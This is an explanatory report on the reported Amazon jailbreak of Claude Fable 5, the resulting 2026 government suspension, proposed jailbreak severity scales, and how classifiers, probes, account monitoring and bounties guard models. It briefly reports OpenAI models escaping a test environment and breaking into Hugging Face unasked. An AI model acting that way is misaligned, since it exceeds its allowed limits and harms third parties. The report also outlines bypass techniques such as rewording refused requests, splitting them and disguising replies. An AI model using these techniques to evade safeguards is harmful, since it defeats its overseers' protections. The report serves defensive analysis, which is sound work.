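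So far, people misusing Claude have mostly used its less capable models. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models, though Claude Fable 5 was taken offline in June 2026 because of a reported jailbreak. Talos cites an OpenAI test as a sign of what stronger agents can do. With some safeguards deliberately relaxed, OpenAI's models escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack a real company. A jailbreak that gave a criminal control of such agents could add far more to the criminal's abilities than a recipe would, unless equally capable models without safeguards were available by then.

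## Why did a reported jailbreak take Claude Fable 5 offline?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using the model, and it switched the model off for everyone. The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5. No attack using their method is known.

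The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days offline.

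### Why an order about foreign nationals affected everyone

The Commerce Department used export controls. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", even if that person is in the United States. The order therefore applied to a French engineer in Boston as well as one in Paris, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

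In principle, Anthropic could have blocked only foreign nationals, but the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking at login might not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, points out that many companies build models into internal tools that send requests automatically, so a foreign employee could use Fable 5 without opening an account. The firm knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls against a specific frontier model.

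### What the Amazon researchers did

The most detailed public account comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who reviewed the researchers' report at Anthropic's request. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), she says the researchers used open-source code with publicly listed flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security issues, but it fixed the code when they asked it to do that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes.

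A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Kahn (2026) notes in *Fix this code* that an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses in someone else's software. Anthropic also acknowledges that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Moussouris didn't consider any of this a bypass. She argued that defenders need to be able to ask for a fix, an explanation and a test, and that providing these is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them. She thought nobody could meaningfully fix the supposed vulnerability, and that trying to would only make the model worse for defence. In an interview with The Atlantic, quoted by Willison, she said Anthropic was not paying her.

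But as with the hackers who posed as security testers, the model has no good way to tell a programmer fixing her own code from a thief studying a stolen copy.

### The government's reasons

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter ordering the suspension gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

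The administration publicly cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could use jailbreaks to bypass the models' safeguards against malicious use, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that officials attributed the jailbreak report to a "highly credible trusted partner". It also says that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Politico reported that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, so the order was apparently not their first step.

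Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, soon after the researchers' discovery, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The officials decided to cut off access, and President Trump approved.

The order can be defended better than the government defended it in public. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. An official who heard, three days after the launch, that a change of wording had got past one of those safeguards could reasonably wonder what else would. CNAS also notes that, according to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute had built a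 jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. If officials thought a serious attack was even slightly likely, they may have thought it was worth losing one model for a few weeks to reduce that risk.

Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic had inflamed tensions by choosing Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", and that this might have helped bring on the controls. How much this mattered is uncertain, because the claim comes from one anonymous source.

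### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, which about 100 security professionals signed. The signatories understood the government's argument to be that Fable 5 offered unique uplift, and replied that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since 2025. They also wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at such work, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's praise of Mythos 5.

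The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence of what the researchers got out of Fable 5, but weaker evidence of what they could have got. They tested it on listed and planted flaws that other models could also find, so the test can't show whether the same request, applied to different code, would have led Fable 5 to a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but the evidence it describes comes from the flaws in the report.

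Anthropic's description of the incident also changed. On June 12 it mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and called the technique a potential narrow jailbreak. By June 30 it had acknowledged the exploit demonstration, but it placed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in its mildest category. A few days later Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which includes developing exploits but not fixing simple or already identified flaws. The demonstration therefore seems to be something Anthropic itself wants blocked, even if a weaker model could have written the same code.

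To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company says testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

When the classifier blocks a request, the software passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. If those tests are right, the classifier keeps very little from an attacker who wants what the Amazon researchers got. It makes more sense as a precaution against someone using the same approach to reach Fable 5's greater abilities. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, the kind of problem Moussouris had predicted.

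### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that is probably harmless and that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour and little else, so an attacker who needs help with several stages of a break-in would need several such jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour with one technique.

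Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and suspects that no developer can currently prevent them all. It said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 as of June 30. On this view, the government had recalled a model over a weakness that every model has. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. This warning is probably too sweeping, since a government could apply the standard only to models with unusually dangerous abilities. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

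### How to score a jailbreak's severity

At the time of the order, the industry had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in early July it published a proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The score depends on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other models. This is uplift under another name.
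- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published prompt gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets zero.

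Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, explains that the four scores are added together. With *G* for capability gain, *B* for breadth, *W* for ease of weaponisation and *D* for discoverability,

total = G + B + W + D, provided that G > 0

The total determines the level, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If *G* is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. If *G* is above zero, the scores are added, so a jailbreak can gain points for being easy and well known even if it helps attackers only slightly.

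The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding it today gives them nothing because every security scanner already detects it.

Reviewers can raise the resulting level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. Moussouris said the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed. She meant this as a defence of Fable 5, but under this rule it could justify a higher level if the capability gain were above zero.

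CNAS proposed four criteria a few days before Anthropic published its scale. Three overlap with Anthropic's: universality, "unlocks" (how dangerous the output is) and diffusion. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange, for a longer conversation or for an agent's extended work. Depth is a useful addition because jailbroken agents pose a greater risk.

The two proposals differ more over who should decide. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each attack and test it on models from across the industry. This might have answered the question about weaker models in days. Leaving the job to developers has drawbacks, which Gleave describes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, drawing on experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release. Gleave finds that developers listen to reports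 but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee any action.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own scale for grading jailbreaks. Its members had already named advanced cyber threats as a key risk in their safety policies, but its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published that February, acknowledged that thresholds for such risks were challenging to set. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the November proposal to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. Ferreira lists three factors: capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match Anthropic's first three criteria, but the list doesn't include discoverability. Competitors may find the proposal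 easier to accept because it comes from an industry group, whereas Anthropic published its draft days after getting its own model back. It still doesn't meet Gleave's objection, because the Forum's members are developers too.

### Scoring an insult and a cyberattack

Two invented cases show what these scales measure. In the first, a customer gets a shop's chatbot to insult her and posts a screenshot that millions of people see. In the second, someone publishes a prompt that gets a leading model to help with almost any stage of a cyberattack, well enough to speed up even experts. The table applies Anthropic's criteria because the company has published the rules for combining them.

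| Criterion | Insult from a shop's chatbot | Universal cyber jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, as anyone can write an insult | Highest, as it speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Not scored | High, as it works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | High, as it works on the first try |
| Discoverability | Not scored | High, as the prompt is public |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

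The Forum's three factors would presumably separate the cases just as sharply, because an insult adds nothing to what an attacker can do. The score wouldn't depend on how many people see the screenshot or how much it harms the shop's name. Anthropic also excludes techniques that reveal a system prompt, since it publishes Claude's system prompts. These aren't defects in a scale meant for cyberattacks, but a retailer that used it to rank its own chatbot's failures would put the DPD poem, the $1 Chevrolet and a harmless coding question on the same level.

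The Amazon finding is harder to score. If Anthropic is right that the technique added nothing to what weaker models could do, its capability gain is zero and it belongs at CJS-0, alongside the insult. If the gain was even slightly above zero, the other criteria also count. The technique would now get full marks for discoverability because its wording has appeared in news headlines, but the manual steps Moussouris described would lower its score for ease of weaponisation. In June, the scale would have narrowed the dispute to one testable question, whether the technique added any capability, without settling it.

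### What the suspension cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost its newest public model three days after launch. The lost revenue is hard to judge from outside, because customers could still use Opus 4.8 and the company's other models. Switching also meant extra work for customers. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every tool that might call Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and to check their contracts and data rules before sending the work to another model.

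The timing was also bad for Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion in May and had recently filed to sell shares to the public. Bove observes that open hostility with the administration could hinder the offering, as could the risk that the government might switch off the company's models whenever it saw fit. Investors now have to consider that risk even if no jailbreak of a Claude model ever helps a criminal.

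By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had promised to expand the government's early access to major new models and their safeguards, provide its own staff to help test them, and supply computing power for government research. It was also setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. Some of this extended work Anthropic was already doing with the government, so not all of it was a response to the jailbreak report.

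A developer can therefore suffer commercial and regulatory losses from a jailbreak with no known harmful use, and possibly from one that gave attackers nothing new. Unlike the DPD and Chevrolet dealer chatbots, Fable 5 hadn't said anything embarrassing, and many security professionals publicly defended it. The losses came about because a few officials had concluded that its safeguards might not hold, and they had the power to act.

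## How do developers make safeguards harder to circumvent?

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026 with a new classifier rather than a new model. A developer can train a small classifier in a few weeks, while retraining a large model takes longer and may break things that already worked. Anthropic used the classifier alongside several other safeguards. Developers also monitor models' internal activity, look for suspicious accounts, and train models to resist known tricks. Each measure stops some attacks but adds expense, delay or mistaken refusals.

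### Training the model to resist

The most direct method is adversarial training. People or programs attack the model, and the developer collects the attacks that worked and trains the model further to refuse those prompts. The attackers then start again on the new version.

Training models to resist jailbreaks works well against attacks the developer has already seen. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried 19 published attacks on several models, using 100 prohibited requests. The DAN role play, with five attempts at each request, got no prohibited answers from GPT-4o and one from Claude Sonnet 4, fewer than the seven and five that asking plainly got. Luo and Han think the likely reason is training against fixed personas. However, an attack that disguises the request succeeded on 98 of the 100 requests with GPT-4o and 60 with Claude Sonnet 4, although it had 36 attempts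 at each request rather than five. Both models are old now, but the pattern matches Wei and colleagues' results from 2023, when models trained against role play were still vulnerable to other attacks.

Adversarial training continually needs new attacks, and it can make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble them. Developers therefore add examples of requests that look suspicious but that the model should answer. They may also have to repeat the work for each new model or system prompt. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) looked for a way to protect many models with less work, using defences that add text to the prompt instead of retraining the model. Across 82 models, a defence tuned on one model worked best on others that gave similar answers, even if another company had made them. Tuning defences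 on three well-chosen models was enough to cover all 82.

A developer can also train a model to rank instructions by their source, which OpenAI calls an instruction hierarchy. In some training examples, the user's message conflicts with the system prompt. For instance, a shop's system prompt might tell the model to discuss only the shop's products, and a customer might tell it to forget that rule. The training rewards the model for following the system prompt in these cases. Other examples contain no conflict, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore users.

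Training a model to rank instructions by who wrote them should make it harder to redirect a shop's bot the way Chris Bakke redirected the Chevrolet dealer's. But it works only if the model can tell who wrote what, and Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion suggest that models often judge this by writing style. The ranking also doesn't block a harmful request that no higher-ranked instruction forbids. If the training goes too far, a bot may refuse a reasonable request just because the deployer hadn't thought of it.

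Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can train them to check requests against written safety rules as they reason. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. It should help most with disguised requests, because the model can decode them before it starts to reply. It can also reduce over-refusal, since the model can work out that a question about poisonous plants probably comes from a worried parent. The extra tokens cost money and delay the reply. Reasoning can't supply missing facts, such as whether someone really is an authorised security tester.

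However a model is trained, the decision to refuse still rests with the model the attacker is talking to. The classifiers around it keep running even if the attacker gets past its refusals. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic made this point after a researcher shared supposedly jailbroken answers from Fable 5. The company said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

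### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic built classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The work begins with a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content that is separate from the document guiding Claude's general behaviour. It permits explaining high-school chemistry but prohibits explaining how to acquire restricted chemicals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a plainer account of the research, gives the example of permitting recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The list includes permitted content because a classifier trained only on prohibited chemistry might learn to block chemistry in general.

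Language models then turn these rules into training data:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests covering each category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Another model filters out any refusals.
3. Software makes the examples more varied by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model given descriptions of known jailbreaks generates new attacks.
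5. The developer adds ordinary harmless requests, collected by contractors, to reduce false alarms.

When staff learn of a new danger, they can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without waiting for thousands of real attacks.

The 2025 system used two classifiers, one of which checked the user's message before the model answered. It was also trained to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, since a coded reply might look innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the message.

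The other checked the reply. Chatbots usually display a reply as they write it, so the classifier couldn't wait for the end. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete reply would turn out to be harmful. If *sₜ* is the estimate after token *t* and *θ* is the threshold for blocking, the software stops a reply of *T* tokens when

max(s₁, s₂, …, s_T) > θ

The classifier stops a reply at the first token where its estimate of harm exceeds the threshold, even if the reply would have ended harmlessly. Because one high estimate is enough to stop a reply, training gradually shifts from correcting the estimate at every token, which keeps learning stable, to correcting the highest estimate so far. This teaches the classifier to keep its estimates low until it has good evidence of harm. A lower threshold catches more harmful replies but also interrupts more harmless ones.

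### The 2025 tests

The published results come from two versions of the system. The prototype was designed to put safety far ahead of convenience. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, and about 183 actively took part. Over two months, they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the prototype, to answer ten prohibited questions, for rewards of up to $15,000 each.

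None of the testers found a universal jailbreak. Of 113 reports, none got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, though nine got answers of that standard to more than six. Most of the best reports exploited the automatic grading. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long replies that scored points through their length. One reported jailbreak looked universal until Anthropic found a software error that had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged a reply, which shows that safeguards also depend on the code that acts on the classifier's decisions.

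The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so nobody could have sold it as a product.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that got only some of the answers would still show worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues' reasoning was that making such a weapon takes many steps, and that a non-expert would need reliable help with nearly all of them. Suppose there are ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten is

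0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. The researchers used the same 60%, based on their most successful tester, in a more elaborate illustration. This is reassuring about complete beginners. An attacker with some training could fill the remaining gaps from other sources, so Willison's objection still has force.

For the improved version, Anthropic used smaller classifiers, expanded the list of permitted content and concentrated on chemical weapons. In a test of about 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Running the classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7%.

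Automated attacks don't adapt the way people do, so in February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic judged borderline universal. The successful methods included familiar attacks such as encodings, role play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

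The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a weapon could find that out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally have updated them. Even so, the challenge is probably a better guide than the prototype to what a usable system could do at the time, because the prototype was hard to jailbreak partly because it refused almost half of all requests.

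### Reading the model's internal activity

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or get the model to disguise its reply so that it looked harmless when read without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses both with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the message that prompted it. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers.

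To save compute, the researchers first ran all traffic through a lighter classifier, which passed about 10% of it to the better one. Many false alarms were acceptable at this first stage because the lighter classifier only referred suspicious exchanges and didn't refuse them.

They then replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, which reads the internal activity of the model as it writes. In its simplest form, the probe calculates

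P(harmful | first t tokens) = σ(w · aₜ + b)

where *aₜ* is the model's internal activity at token *t*, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and *σ* converts any score into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't set off the alarm. The guarded model has already computed this activity in order to write, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. For one open model of 27 billion parameters, the researchers put it at about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

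Anthropic also considers probes harder to fool, since an attacker can influence what a model writes more easily than its internal activity. This fits the earlier finding that a model's internal signal of harm often persists during a jailbreak. Some disguises weaken the signal at first, which is one reason to keep a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two classifiers. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

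In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and refers about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. The decision on those exchanges depends on a weighted sum of the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares this system with its predecessors. In the table, "serious weakness" means an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions.

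| System | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Testers made about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the final system over about 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model.

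The cost saving is certain, but the other improvements are less so. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious weaknesses. Even at that rate, there would have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none if every attempt were equally likely to succeed, so luck may explain part of the difference. Anthropic describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than in the original system, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The new rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design.

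Test results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even when a classifier is very accurate, most of the requests it blocks can be harmless, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It would block 990 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

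- It stops 990 harmful requests and misses 10.
- It also blocks 0.1% of 9,999,000 legitimate requests, which is about 10,000.

The share of blocks that are correct is therefore

990 / (990 + 9,999) ≈ 9%

About ten legitimate requests are blocked for every harmful one. Halving the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise the share of blocks that are correct only to about 17%. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. Annoying 10,000 users may be justified to prevent help with a biological weapon, but it would not be worthwhile for a shop to lose ten customers to stop one rude joke.

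A classifier's blocks are much more likely to be correct when harmful requests are more common. Among accounts that already look suspicious, perhaps one request in 100 is harmful. Of 10,000 requests from these accounts, the same classifier would stop 99 harmful ones and block about 10 legitimate ones, so about 91% of its blocks would be correct. Developers therefore have good reason to combine classifiers with information about the account, and not to ban anyone over a single block.

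### The safety margin on Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately accepted more false alarms on Fable 5. It gave the classifiers a larger "safety margin" than at any earlier launch, meaning that they block more requests that are probably harmless. At launch, Anthropic expected the classifiers to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Users then usually got an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal, which made a false alarm less disruptive.

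Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a system to test it. It tries to allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group, low-risk work, falls between high-risk and benign and includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow much of this work, but it blocks a large share of it as a safety margin.

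The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a minor jailbreak reaches only the margin and not the dangerous material beyond it. The classifier that Anthropic added in June 2026, after the Amazon report, caused still more false alarms in ordinary coding.

Fable 5's safety margin was widest in biology. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results, because perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff later consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained it. In tests, this cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still didn't handle professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

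In September 2026 the next version, Fable 5.1, reduced interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards by about 60% per session in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the reduction came because Anthropic now allowed the model to look for software flaws, though not to write code exploiting them. The figure therefore doesn't show how much the classifier improved at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

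Anthropic also lets vetted security and life-science professionals apply for looser safeguards, because no classifier can identify who is asking from the text alone. Checking identities takes time, though, and excludes people without the right employer or documents. A set of American organisations were the first to get access to Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards.

### Watching accounts and keeping records

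A classifier that stops 99% of harmful requests will eventually let one through if the attacker keeps trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But those attempts would also set off about 99 alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest user who makes 1,000 requests should expect to set off about one. Reviewing the whole account can therefore distinguish an attacker from an honest user when a single message can't. This comparison overstates how well the method works, because false alarms aren't spread evenly among users. A toxicologist or a security engineer may set off dozens in a week of legitimate work.

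The developer has to keep records to see such patterns. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that since June 2026 the company has kept prompts and replies from Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, including those of business customers whose conversations it previously didn't store. It does this partly to detect attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, and espionage and extortion campaigns that may become visible only across many requests. Staff can't read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can, mainly when automated systems flag something, and a log records each time they do.

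Many banks, hospitals and law firms found this hard to accept, because strict rules govern who may see their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise announced in September 2026. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, Anthropic's software analyses them, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

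This protects privacy and should still help a bank catch a thief using an employee's stolen login. It looks weaker against a customer that is itself misusing the model, since the customer reviews the warnings. Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention until the new system was ready, which reduced its ability to detect slow attacks.

A developer that finds an abuser can ban their account. This takes little effort and ends the account's access immediately, but the person may return with a new account or a stolen API key. A mistaken ban can also cut off a business that depends on the model.

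### Paying people to break in

Bug bounties let a developer find some jailbreaks before criminals do, and they cost little compared with building a model. Anthropic paid about $95,000 in the prototype test. In the public challenge, four teams shared $55,000 in prizes, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. In May 2025, Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or public forums, if the jailbreaks related to biological threats. This is useful because the person who notices a jailbreak is often not the one who made it.

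Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a private bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Such a result depends on who took part and what they were paid for. In the prototype test, testers earned the reward for an answer with half the detail of an unrestricted one, so they had little reason to seek a more detailed answer. A criminal with a working jailbreak may also prefer to keep it secret. When a bounty reveals a weakness, the developer has to fix it, and the fix may cause more false alarms.

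### Do layers make up for weak defences?

Researchers have defeated many published defences by studying how each one works and designing attacks against it, a method called adaptive testing. The usual reply is that a beatable defence can still be worth having. Combining several layers of defence, known as defence in depth, makes an attack slower and more expensive and gives the developer more chances to notice it. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 was to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

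If three layers each let through 10% of attacks and failed independently, only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% would pass all three. Real layers do worse, because a disguise that fools one often fools another. This is why it matters that Cunningham and colleagues' probe and classifier made different mistakes. A second copy of the same classifier would add cost and almost no protection.

Luo and Han tested 15 defences, alone and in combination. They found that no single defence was best in every case, but that well-chosen combinations greatly improved safety with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. They considered only attacks made in a single message, so their results provide little evidence of how well the defences work against gradual escalation.

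Some evidence suggests that layered safeguards make attacks harder. SC Media reports that the outside team Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite Fable 5's safeguards, but needed custom software and five days of repeated attempts. That much work might deter a casual attacker, but probably not a government.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak protects a model only while each attacker has to find their own. If someone publishes a jailbreak, everyone else can use it without that effort. The developer then has to find out quickly and update the classifiers before many people have used it. Account monitoring, bug reports, and classifiers that staff can retrain from written rules all help with this.

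### What happens when anyone can download the model?

Most of these layers work only when the model runs on computers controlled by the developer or a company it deals with. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the classifiers and the probe, and can write their own system prompt. Any records of its use stay with that person, and the developer has no account to ban.

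A model released with open weights keeps its refusal training, but further training can remove it. A company that offers an open model through its own website can add classifiers and monitor accounts there, but these safeguards don't apply to copies run elsewhere.

Developers can't recall or repair those copies. Anthropic could add a new classifier for every user of Fable 5 within weeks, whereas the developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the old one can keep it. The remaining protection has to come from decisions developers make before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data or not publishing the weights of a model with especially dangerous abilities. Leaving material out has a drawback, because the same knowledge of viruses or software flaws is useful to doctors and security defenders.

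Open weights can also help people attack closed models. An attacker can use the weights to calculate which changes to a prompt make a refusal less likely, then try the resulting prompt on a commercial chatbot. In Luo and Han's tests on Claude Sonnet 4, one such attack, with 15 attempts at each request, worked on 44 of 100 requests, compared with 5 for plain requests.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can copy a model's abilities. Anthropic says that people attempt this on an industrial scale, sometimes through thousands of fake accounts, and could then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. Fable 5 therefore has classifiers for distillation as well as for cyberattacks and biology. Each of a competitor's requests might be harmless on its own, so the developer has to look for patterns across accounts.

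## What can a company do to keep its own chatbot on topic?

Developers train their models not to provide things that almost nobody should get from a chatbot, such as help with weapons. The poem about DPD wasn't that kind of content, so the model's developer had no reason to prevent it.

A company has to add its own protection to keep its chatbot on topic, because general safeguards do little to enforce its particular rules. In *PluralisticBehaviorSuite* (2025), Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA used a model to write rules for 300 imaginary business chatbots, such as an online school's assistant that must not edit students' essays. They then sent requests that the rules prohibited. When GPT-4o hadn't seen the rules, 37.6% of its replies broke them, at least arguably. A moderation model trained to spot violence, abuse and similar harms flagged 0.2% of the replies.

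Suppose an airline wants a chatbot that answers questions about bookings, baggage, cancellations and refunds. The airline can design it to make bad replies less likely and, assuming that some will still occur, to limit the damage they can do.

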